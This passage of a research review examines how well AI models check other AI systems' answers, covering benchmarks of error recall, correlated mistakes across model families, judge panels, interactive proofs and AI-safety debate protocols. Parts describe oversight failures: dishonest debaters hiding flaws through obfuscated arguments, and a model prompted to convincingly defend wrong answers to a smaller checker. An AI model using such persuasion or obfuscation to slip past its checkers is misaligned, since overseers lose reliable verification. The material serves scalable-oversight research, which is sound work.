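The strongest recent result for AI checkers comes from economics. From January to April 2026, a project at the University of Zurich used AI to write 1,000 papers on the effects of government policies, far more than people could review by hand. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested whether models could do the reviewing. They created the Classification of Research Errors and Defects (CRED) and a benchmark that measures recall, the share of planted errors that a checker finds.

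The first reasoning models found around 30 percent of the errors, about 18 months before the paper's September 2026 version. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99 percent. The lowest cost of finding half the errors fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

The 99 percent figure is for papers with a single planted error. Recall was lower when a paper contained several errors, which is more realistic if AI-written papers are as unreliable as the project's founders feared. If a checker has a 90 percent chance of finding each error, independently, it would find all five errors in a paper only 59 percent of the time. For this reason, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which tests error detection in mathematical proofs and papers, also reports how often a checker finds every known error in a text.

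High recall also isn't enough if a checker reports many errors that aren't there. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert assess whether reported errors were real, but for an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so there is no false-alarm figure to go with the 99 percent recall of Codex 5.6 Sol. The checkers' stated confidence was also too unreliable to show which papers a person could safely leave unread.

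### Is there a sharp threshold?

None of these experiments found a level of difficulty at which error detection suddenly stops, but most of them weren't designed to find one. Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty by how often models succeed, which mixes problems that take many steps with problems that are merely obscure or misleading. If a checker failed suddenly at a different level of difficulty for each type of problem, its average over hundreds of problems would still decline gradually. The CRED results show rapid progress on papers of roughly constant difficulty, so they don't show what happens as papers get harder.

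A direct test would take one type of check, such as comparing the colours at both ends of every link in a network, and increase only the number of links. It would have to record both how often the checker rejects correct colourings and how often it accepts wrong ones, because size can affect these rates quite differently. If each comparison is right 99.99 percent of the time, as in the Facebook example, a checker would accept a correct colouring with 1,000 links about 90 percent of the time, but one with 10,000 links only 37 percent of the time. It would catch a planted error at least 99.99 percent of the time in either network, so a test using only wrong colourings would miss the effect of size.

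A checker with a fixed token budget, by contrast, would have to leave some links unread once the network was too large for that budget. It would miss errors in those links however accurate its individual comparisons were.

### Planted errors and a solver's own

Planted errors make testing easier because researchers know where each one is, whereas experts have to find a solver's own errors and may overlook some. But Pandit and colleagues used only errors that models had made themselves, because planted errors may not resemble these. Changing one step of a correct proof leaves the rest unchanged, so the altered step may clash with what follows. When a strong solver misses a case, the later steps usually fit the mistake, and the error has also survived whatever checking the solver did before it answered.

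Planted errors aren't always easy to find. Ospanov and colleagues designed errors to undermine later parts of the argument, and models graded these proofs less accurately than proofs in which Claude Opus 4.6 had planted the errors. Recall on planted errors therefore depends partly on who planted them and how. Recall of 99 percent, for example, shows that a model can recognise the kinds of error in the test, but not how many of its own errors it would catch. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models judged whether proofs were correct almost as accurately as humans did, but may have been less accurate on proofs they had written themselves.

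## Does it help if the checker is a different model?

A model that misreads a problem while solving it may misread it again while checking the answer. Having a different model check the answer should help, because that model may not make the same mistake. How much it helps depends on how often the two models are wrong on the same problems.

In the earlier example, two checkers that each miss 30 percent of wrong answers must both approve an answer. If they err independently, 9 percent of wrong answers get through, and precision rises from 43 to 69 percent. If the second checker instead misses 70 percent of the wrong answers that got past the first, 21 percent of all wrong answers get through, and precision rises only to about 50 percent.

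More generally, if each checker misses a share *m* of the wrong answers, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *φ*·*m*(1 − *m*)

Here *φ* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if they miss answers independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same ones. In the 21 percent example, *φ* is 0.57.

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) measured this correlation for three small models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. The models judged factual claims from memory, including false ones that the researchers made by changing a number or a name in a true claim. The average correlation between two models' misses was 0.40 for changed numbers and 0.37 for changed names. With a correlation of 0.4, the two checkers in the example would let 17 percent of wrong answers through.

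All three models accepted the same false claim about a number 3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. For false claims about names, the ratio was 18, even though the errors were slightly less correlated. When each model misses few claims, independent models would almost never all miss the same one, so even a handful of joint misses is many times the expected number.

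Some systems ask a person to look at an answer only when the checkers disagree, so they miss any mistake that all the checkers make. When Zhou and Lin gave the same three models a trusted text about each claim, the models never all accepted a false claim.

### A model's own mistakes

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how well models catch their own errors on questions about medical images, such as which side of the body a finding is on. Six models answered questions from five datasets, and each then judged its own answers in a fresh conversation. The models accepted 71 percent of their wrong answers, and 48.5 percent of all their verdicts were wrong.

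A checker that accepts nearly everything will also accept its own errors, so accepting them doesn't show that a model favours its own. The researchers had each of six models judge the wrong answers of all six, without knowing which model had written them. They adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each solver's errors were. The odds that a checker accepted a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had made the error itself. At those odds, a checker that accepts half of other models' errors would accept 70 to 90 percent of its own.

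Hiding the proposed answer so that it can't sway the checker does little good if the checker is the same model, because it usually misreads the image in the same way. When the models solved the problems again without seeing their wrong answers, they gave the same answer or a compatible one 79 percent of the time.

These errors also persisted when models used their own verdicts to revise their answers. After five rounds, 67 to 96 percent of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and accepted by the checker. Only 1.5 to 5.9 percent had become right.

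Jin and colleagues propose a fix called MirageCheck, which replaces the general question "Is this correct?" with a narrower test. After the model has accepted an answer, it solves the problem again without seeing that answer, to get a rival answer. It then writes a neutral question that would distinguish the two. If one answer were a collapsed lung and the other fluid around the lung, for example, the question might be whether an area of the X-ray looks dark or white. In a fresh session, the model sees only the image and this question, and records what it observes. Finally, it decides which answer the observation supports, and still accepts the original only if the observation supports it.

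In a comparison of methods, MirageCheck lowered the average false acceptance rate from 73 percent to 40 percent. But judging from the reported scores, the share of right answers accepted also fell, from 84 to 62 percent. An acceptance was still weak evidence, since it multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only about 1.6, up from 1.15. Over five rounds of revision, average accuracy fell from 41.2 to 38.6 percent with ordinary self-checking. With MirageCheck it ended at 41.3 percent, so the method prevented the decline but barely improved accuracy.

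All six were small open models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, and medical images seem to be unusually difficult. On samples of general images, the false acceptance rates of five models were 22 to 34 percentage points lower. The 71 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about leading models working on text. Models' preference for their own errors may be more general, because Lu and colleagues found something similar in mathematics and logic.

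### Checkers from another family

Lu and colleagues compared self-checking with checking by other models, using 37 open models and nine benchmarks. Their measure, verifier gain, can be written as

gain = *at* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*) − *a*

where *a* is the solver's accuracy, *t* is the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and *f* is its false acceptance rate. The fraction is the precision. It is also the accuracy a solver would reach if it kept trying until the checker accepted an answer, however many attempts that took.

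To test the formula, Lu and colleagues let solvers make up to ten attempts at each problem, using all 144 pairings of 12 models. The measured improvement followed the formula's prediction, more closely with ten attempts than with three.

Their main comparison used 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions or to reason. Self-checking gave the smallest gains, a checker from the same family gave slightly larger ones, and a checker from another family gave the largest. Models that were better at solving problems were no better at improving their own answers. Compared with weaker models, they accepted more of their own errors and more errors from other models in their family, but slightly fewer errors from other families.

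Lu and colleagues think strong models gain little from self-checking because they already check their work while solving. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, but only 1 to 2 percent of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. A model can write "let me check" without checking anything, but if these phrases do reflect real checking, a second check by the same model is unlikely to find an error that the first missed.

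The training that turns a raw text predictor into a model that follows instructions and reasons had a similar effect. It raised solving accuracy by 8 percent for Qwen2.5 and 35 percent for Qwen3. It also made both families accept more of their own wrong answers, so self-checking helped less. However, both became better at checking answers from other families.

The model families in this study were less distinct than their names suggest. The four models labelled DeepSeek are Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained on the output of its own reasoning model, so 17 of the 21 models came from Alibaba's Qwen line. Checkers less closely related to the models they check might do even better. The result also suggests that different training can make a model a more useful checker even when both models come from the same line.

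Lu and colleagues then measured how similar two models' solutions were by converting them into vectors and comparing those. The more similar the solutions, the more wrong answers the checker accepted, both within families and between them. In pairs from different families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. Similarity may not be the whole cause, because two strong models may write similar solutions, and Zhou and colleagues found that a strong solver's errors are harder to catch.

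The type of task mattered too. Checking helped most on school and competition mathematics, Sudoku and satisfiability, and less on matrix multiplication and on questions that depend on knowledge of science, social science or everyday life. Lu and colleagues explain the results on Sudoku and satisfiability by saying that solving these problems takes exponential time, while checking an answer takes polynomial time. But their satisfiability problems had at most eight variables, so there were at most 256 possible answers to try. For problems this small, the difference in how solving and checking times grow can't explain much.

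They also write that checking a matrix product "offers no such shortcut". This is wrong for large matrices, where Freivalds' test is faster than multiplying again, but reasonable for the four-by-four matrices they used. On these, one round of the test takes 48 steps, compared with 64 for repeating the multiplication, and may miss an error half the time.

### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

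*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 models' answers to another 12,032. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time in the first set and 42 percent in the second. If they had picked wrong options at random, they would have matched 33 and 13 percent of the time.

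Part of this excess has causes other than similar flaws in the models. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than if they guessed at random. Answer keys also contain mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 37 models on a test of more than 12,000 questions and found seven questions on which at least 36 of the models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. It attributes this agreement to flaws in the test.

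Agreement on wrong answers matters because checkers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results, as Zhou and colleagues found. Suppose a checker that works this way gets half of the four-option questions wrong that the solver also got wrong. It accepts the solver's answer whenever both chose the same wrong option. If they do so at the 60 percent rate when both are wrong, the checker accepts 30 percent of the solver's wrong answers. It would accept 17 percent if the models chose among the wrong options at random.

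Kim and colleagues used each judge model's own answers as the answer key for marking other models. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong.

Using a checker from another company reduced agreement on wrong answers only a little. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2 percentage points in the first set of questions and 7 in the second, where sharing a basic design added another 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for whether the models came from the same company. A different company name doesn't guarantee a different model, either. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.9 percent of the questions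 that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure removes the agreement one would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

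similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For instance, if two models are each right on 70 percent of four-option questions, they would agree on 52 percent if their errors were independent. They would both be right on 49 percent and choose the same wrong option on another 3 percent. If they instead agree on 76 percent, that is 24 points more than expected, out of a possible 48, so their similarity is 0.5. The full version of the measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

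The researchers compared each of 130 models with others of about the same ability from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, to be correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which scored 10 percentage points higher than the 7B model on the multiple-choice version. These results are correlational, and the researchers point out that proving similarity causes the bias would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

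These findings are compatible with Lu's result that stronger models are better at checking answers from other model families. A stronger checker can solve more problems and so catch more errors in total, even if the errors it misses are increasingly the ones that every strong model makes. In that case, replacing a weak checker with a strong one would help, but adding a second strong one would help less and less as models improve.

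### What a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent judges would provide as much information as a panel of correlated ones. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the number is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between any two of them was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6 (1/0.39).

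The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9.1 percent of cases, whereas nine independent judges would have been wrong in about 0.02 percent. Having the models reason before they answered raised the correlation to 0.46. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from two different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

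Kohli counted a verdict as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of the annotators agreed. They were worth 2.0 on a different task, choosing the better of two replies.

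*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a more favourable result from using the consensus of several models to choose among candidate answers. When DeepSeek-V3.2 generated the candidates, the consensus of other models was more accurate than DeepSeek-V3.2's own choice on all seven benchmarks. In another test, a panel of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2-Thinking chose among answers from Qwen3-235B. The panel beat a single model acting as checker by 2 to 27 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

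The two papers compare panels with different baselines. Kohli's panel was no better than its best member, while the jury was better than a model checking its own answers. Both results can be true if most of the benefit comes from replacing the self-check and little from adding judges. The jury's members may also have been more capable than the self-checking model.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6, which contained 150 planted errors. One review by the same model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent of the errors, while two reviews by the same model found 42.7 percent. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the advantage may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. The data are also incomplete, because the same-model reviews have no raw output on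 file and Song discarded one run after 92 percent of its findings turned out to match, word for word, the script that had created the files.

Panels of different models can also miss the same things when there is no single right answer. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences. Even combined, the eight reviews missed 33 to 47 percent of the weaknesses that human reviewers had noted. The panel's ratings agreed with independent human ratings about as well as ratings from 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ones.

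Nine models then decided whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2 percent of papers when they used the AI reviews, and on 5.8 percent when they used the human reviews. This comparison favours the human reviews, because the conferences had used human reviews to make their decisions. The count of missed weaknesses also leaves out problems that only the models noticed.

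Other papers differ on how much AI reviewers agree with each other. *Position*, a paper arguing against automated peer review, reports a "hivemind effect" of excessive agreement. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers ranked the same 150 papers quite differently, with correlations between pairs ranging from 0.15 to 0.66. Four of them each rated at least 80 percent of the papers "weak accept" or higher, while the other two each did so for at most 17 percent. But differing scores don't show that reviewers find different flaws. One reviewer may be more generous than another, or weigh the same observations differently, and both can still overlook the same mistake in a proof.

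### Combining weak checkers

A majority vote treats every checker as equally good. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, developed a method called Weaver that gives better checkers more weight. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and Weaver chose one using the scores of 33 checkers, none with more than 72 billion parameters. Average accuracy on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge was as follows:

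| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Self-checking | 66.9% |
| Average score from ten highly rated checkers | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice | 91.9% |

Weaver achieved over four fifths of the possible improvement on the first answer, while a plain average of checkers achieved almost none.

To weight the checkers, Weaver estimates how accurate each one is, mostly without an answer key, from how often they agree. Suppose half of the answers are right and each checker is equally good at judging right and wrong ones. Checkers A and B agree on 74 percent of answers, A and C on 66 percent, and B and C on 62 percent. If they err independently and are all better than chance, their accuracies must be 90 percent for A, 80 for B and 70 for C. Weaver solves a larger version of this problem, without assuming that half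 the answers are right or that checkers judge right and wrong answers equally well.

The calculation can be badly wrong if the checkers aren't independent. Suppose A, B and C are each 70 percent accurate, but C is a copy of B. B and C then agree on every answer, and A agrees with each of them on 58 percent. From these agreement rates, the calculation gives an accuracy of 100 percent for B and C and only 58 percent for A. It therefore puts the most weight on the two checkers that share their mistakes and very little on A, the only one that could correct them.

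Real checkers are rarely exact copies, and Weaver's results show that the method can work even when the checkers aren't strictly independent. But Kohli found that a related method, which also estimates accuracy without an answer key, lowered the nine judges' combined accuracy from 72.0 to 70.7 percent on the sentence task. Weighting them by their true accuracy raised it only to 72.2 percent. Those judges were about equally good, with error rates between 28 and 36 percent, so weighting could do little to improve the result. Weaver's checkers had success rates that differed by as much as 37.5 percentage points, so it could gain a lot by ignoring the bad ones.

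Weaver also needs the correct answers to about 1 percent of the questions, to estimate how often the solver is right, and it has to discard the least reliable checkers before combining the rest. Running all the checkers on 100 answers takes a lot of compute. The researchers therefore trained a model with 400 million parameters to imitate the combined scores, which kept about 98 percent of the accuracy with a small fraction of the compute. Each additional checker helped less than the one before, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to biases that the checkers share on hard examples.

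The solver must also produce right answers often enough for the checkers to find them. Weaver had trouble selecting a right answer on AIMO 2024, a set of harder competition problems not included in the averages above, because so few of the answers were right. Generating more answers helped because it gave Weaver more right ones to choose from.

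## Can a limited checker verify answers it could never find?

A checker that can't solve a problem can still question a solver that can. If the checker chooses its questions at random, a solver defending a false claim can't prepare for them and will probably get some wrong. Theorists call this kind of questioning an interactive proof.

### Telling two networks apart

Two networks have the same structure if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose a solver claims that two networks have different structures. A single such renaming would refute the claim, but Shu, Zhao and colleagues note in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) that nobody knows a kind of short certificate that would confirm such a claim whenever it is true. Simple counts aren't enough, because networks with different structures can have the same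 counts. A ring of six points and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six links, with two links at every point.

The checker can test the claim without comparing the networks:

1. It secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two networks.
2. It shuffles the names of that network's points and sends the solver the shuffled copy.
3. It asks which network the copy came from, and rejects the claim if the answer is wrong.

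If the structures differ, a capable solver always answers correctly. With the ring and the triangles, it only has to check whether the copy is in one piece. If the structures are the same, a shuffled copy of one network looks just like a shuffled copy of the other, so even a solver with unlimited computing power can only guess. A false claim therefore passes one round with probability 1/2 and *k* rounds with probability 2^−*k*, the same limit as in Freivalds' test.

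The hardest thing the checker does is shuffle a list of names. It gets strong evidence that the networks differ, but the evidence doesn't show how.

### Adding up every case

A similar method, called sum-check, works for claims about every possible case, such as the claim that no route is shorter than a given one. It turns logical conditions into arithmetic and lets a checker verify that the number of shorter routes is zero without going through the routes.

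Take the condition "*x* or *y*", and write 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression *x* + *y* − *xy* equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. Three of the four combinations satisfy the condition, so the expression adds up to 3 over all four. Suppose the solver claims that the total is 4:

1. The checker asks for a formula in *x* that already adds up both values of *y*. The true formula is *x* + 1, but its values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 add up to 3. To support its claim, the solver sends the constant 2 instead, which adds up to 4.
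2. The checker picks a random number for *x*, say 7. The solver's formula gives 2 there, while the true one gives 8.
3. The checker asks for a formula in *y* with *x* fixed at 7. The true one is 7 − 6*y*, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 8. The solver needs a total of 2, so it sends 4 − 6*y*.
4. The checker picks a random number for *y*, say 5. The solver's formula gives −26. The checker then puts 7 and 5 into the original expression, gets −23, and rejects the claim.

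The solver escapes detection only if the checker picks a random number where the false formula agrees with the true one, as it would have at *x* = 1. Two different formulas whose highest power is *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so a checker that picks from a huge range of numbers will almost certainly avoid them. Shu and colleagues' version has up to 400 variables and about 2 × 10¹⁸ numbers to pick from. The checker asks at most 400 questions about a sum with up to 10¹²⁰ terms, yet it accepts a false total less than once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

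The class IP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a checker can verify every "yes" in this way. The checker runs in polynomial time and can use random numbers, while the solver may have unlimited computing power. The checker must accept true claims with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3, and repeating the check shrinks both errors. Building on the sum-check method, Adi Shamir proved that IP equals PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory. A polynomial-time checker can therefore verify the answer to any such question, even if the algorithm would need exponential time to find it.

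This contradicts the fourth step of Sikka and Sikka's two-agent argument, that a reliable check takes about as much computation as solving the problem. The problem of confirming that a route is the shortest seemed to support that step, but it is in coNP and therefore in PSPACE, so a checker that can question a strong enough solver can do it in polynomial time. Polynomial time can still be more than a particular checker has. For many tasks already in P, though, later protocols require the checker to do an amount of work only roughly proportional to the size of the input.

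### What the theorem assumes

Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, applies to claims with an exact mathematical definition. Sum-check works only if the checker can write the whole task as arithmetic, which it can't do for "this contract protects the buyer". *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) points out that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that consult a black box, such as a person whose judgement nobody can express as a formula.

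The solver must also be able to answer the checker's questions. The Held–Karp method can find the shortest route through 40 cities, but supplying the formulas for sum-check can mean adding up astronomically many cases. A solver may therefore find the right answer and still be unable to prove it this way. This failure makes the checker reject true claims but doesn't cause it to accept false ones.

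Finally, the checker must follow the protocol without error. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, calculate what happens if it doesn't. Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and *c* the lowest probability that the checker performs the check correctly. In the worst case, every botched check lets the false claim through, so it passes a round with probability

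1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

They had human checkers in mind, but the formula applies equally to a language model. In the network test *q* is 1/2. If the solver always answers correctly when the claim is true, and the checker rejects after any failed round, the guarantees are as follows:

| Rounds | False claim accepted, at most (*c* = 99%) | True claim accepted, at least (*c* = 99%) | False claim accepted, at most (*c* = 90%) | True claim accepted, at least (*c* = 90%) |
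|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3% | 95% | 5.0% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 90% | 0.3% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 82% | 0.0006% | 12% |

Asking more questions makes a false claim less likely to pass, even when the checker is careless, but it also gives a true claim more chances to fail. The checker can avoid rejecting true claims by allowing some failed rounds. With *c* = 90 percent, a true claim passes at least 90 of 100 rounds on average, and a false one passes at most 55. If the checker's mistakes are independent, accepting any claim that passes at least 73 rounds keeps both error rates below 0.2 percent.

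Random questions are less revealing when few of them can expose an error. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. If the schedule breaks only one requirement, a random spot check has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the problem. An organiser who performs 90 percent of checks correctly would need over 300 passed checks to bring the probability of accepting a bad schedule down to 5 percent, so going through the whole list would be quicker. Sum-check does much better because one wrong term changes the formulas almost everywhere, so nearly any random question can expose it.

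### Letting two solvers argue

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. Each model has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. If one claims that a route is the shortest, the other can show a shorter one, and the judge only has to add up the length of each route and compare them.

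Debate also works for long computations. Suppose one debater claims to know where the disks are after the 1,048,575 moves that solve the twenty-disk Towers of Hanoi. It states the position halfway through, and its opponent says which half contains a mistake. They split that half in the same way, and after about 20 splits they disagree about a single move, which the judge can check. A computation of 2ⁿ steps takes about *n* splits. Irving and colleagues showed that debates with a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE.

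Unlike sum-check, this procedure doesn't require anyone to write the task as arithmetic. The disputed step can be a matter of human judgement, such as whether one clause of a contract contradicts another. But the honest debater has to know the position halfway through a computation that may be exponentially long.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues remove that requirement for computations of polynomial length. If solving the problem takes *T* steps, their honest debater needs only about *T* log *T* steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgements, however large *T* is. Under further assumptions, they also prove a version for human judgements that vary from one occasion to the next, and they formalise its main theorem in Lean. If a model writes a long contract, a person could in principle supervise it by reading only a few disputed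 sentences. This works only if the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and the reasoning consists of steps that people could have checked with enough time.

### Flaws that nobody can find

A dishonest debater can exploit the need to name a faulty step by presenting an argument so large that its opponent can't find the mistake, even though the opponent can tell the conclusion is wrong. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem.

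For example, suppose a debater falsely claims that a 600-digit number is prime. It divides the possible divisors into a million ranges and asserts that none of them contains a divisor. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing a divisor, which can be far harder to find. If the honest debater has to pick a range, it will probably pick one that contains no divisor. In this case it could present the test instead, but other questions may offer no such alternative. The judge can't reject all arguments of this kind, because the same argument would be correct for a number that is prime.

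Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the honest debater can follow the whole computation. In 2025 the same researchers proposed prover-estimator debate for cases where the honest debater can't. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. The prover must then choose an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

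In the example, the estimator can give each assertion a probability of 99.9999 percent, which is consistent with one of the million being false, so it no longer has to find the false one. The prover has to find an estimate that is clearly wrong, and it can't do that if it hasn't found the divisor either. The researchers proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided the argument is stable, meaning slight changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion.

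An argument with a million steps isn't stable if a single wrong step makes it fail. To prove a true claim, the prover needs an argument that still holds when there are small doubts about its parts, and some true claims may not have one. The protocol therefore deals with obfuscation partly by excluding some correct arguments.

### When language models ask the questions

Experiments with language models and people as judges have given mixed results. Zhang and colleagues cite three studies in which judges were more accurate after a debate than after questioning a single model that argued for the wrong answer half the time. In some of these experiments, the debaters could read a long article that the judge couldn't, so debate helped the judge get information, which is different from helping it check a hard computation.

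Debate did worse at finding errors. In *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), pairs of models checked GPT-4's answers on three tasks, such as writing a mathematics problem that met a list of requirements. One model in each pair also served as judge. The researchers used the F1 score, which is high only if a checker finds most of the faulty answers and raises few false alarms. In all eight pairings, competitive debate scored lower than the better model working alone. GPT-4o-mini and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 each scored about 75 out of 100 alone, but only 32 when they debated each other.

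The debaters misrepresented the requirements, made overconfident claims or steered the discussion to side issues. The judge had to weigh whole arguments. In the theoretical protocols, persuasion doesn't matter because the judge decides a single step that it can check.

When Chen and colleagues told the models to cooperate and fill in what the other had missed, seven of the eight pairs scored higher than their better member did alone. The gains were modest, and because most answers in this benchmark are faulty, a checker can score well by objecting to nearly everything. On the mathematics task, for example, the scores of GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B imply that together they flagged every faulty answer, but that over a third of the answers they flagged were correct.

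In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tested a closer imitation of an interactive proof. The solver gives an answer with three to five short supporting claims. The checker, also a language model, can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the claim that seems weakest. The exchange can usually last up to 12 turns. An answer passes only if the checker accepts it and the solver hasn't changed it during the exchange.

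Zhang and colleagues later worked out how often right and wrong answers passed in these experiments. The questions were the 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond and 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test that covers many subjects.

| Questions | Solver | Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
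| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) | 94% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) | 98% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) | 97% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) | 15% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) | 59% |

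On GPQA Diamond, the Claude and GPT checkers were useful even though each was smaller than its solver. The Gemini pair's high precision is little evidence of how good its checker was, because the solver was already right 96 percent of the time. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted a larger share of Sonnet's wrong answers than of its right ones. That difference could be due to chance, but Haiku's acceptance clearly wasn't evidence that an answer was right. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all.

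A checker in a true interactive proof can recognise a wrong reply to its own question without understanding the subject. In these experiments, however, Haiku had to judge whether a reply about chemistry or history was true. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the guarantees they prove therefore don't apply here.

A stronger checker mainly rejected fewer correct answers. When Sedoc and colleagues replaced Flash-Lite with GPT-5.5-pro and allowed up to six attempts per question, the share of Gemini's answers that passed rose from 57 to 75 percent, while precision stayed at 97 percent. This took about 29 model calls per question instead of four.

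Questioning may also improve little on a simpler method. Sedoc and colleagues asked Sonnet each GPQA question eight times and kept only unanimous answers. This kept 72 percent of the answers, of which 91.5 percent were right. Questioning by Haiku kept 55 percent, of which 93.5 percent were right.

Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to every GPQA question. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers, or 6 percent. When the researchers also told Sonnet that the checker was a smaller model and to keep its defence convincing, Haiku accepted 18, or 9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Haiku accepted a larger share of Sonnet's unprompted mistakes, 15 percent, but there were only 47 of these, so the comparison is uncertain. The unprompted mistakes probably came on harder questions, where Haiku was also more likely to be wrong. Tests that use deliberately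 wrong answers may therefore understate how often a checker accepts unprompted mistakes.

### Proving an answer to a program

The theoretical guarantees apply when the checker is a program, but it is less clear whether a language model can act as the solver. Shu and colleagues tested this with MERLIN-BENCH, a set of 100 cases released in November 2026. In 36 cases, the model submits a single certificate. In 40, it must answer several rounds of questions, as in the network test and sum-check. The other 24 use existing formal tools such as Lean. The model can write and run code, but it has only ten minutes and one attempt. In the question-and-answer cases, a false claim has less than a one in eight million chance of passing.

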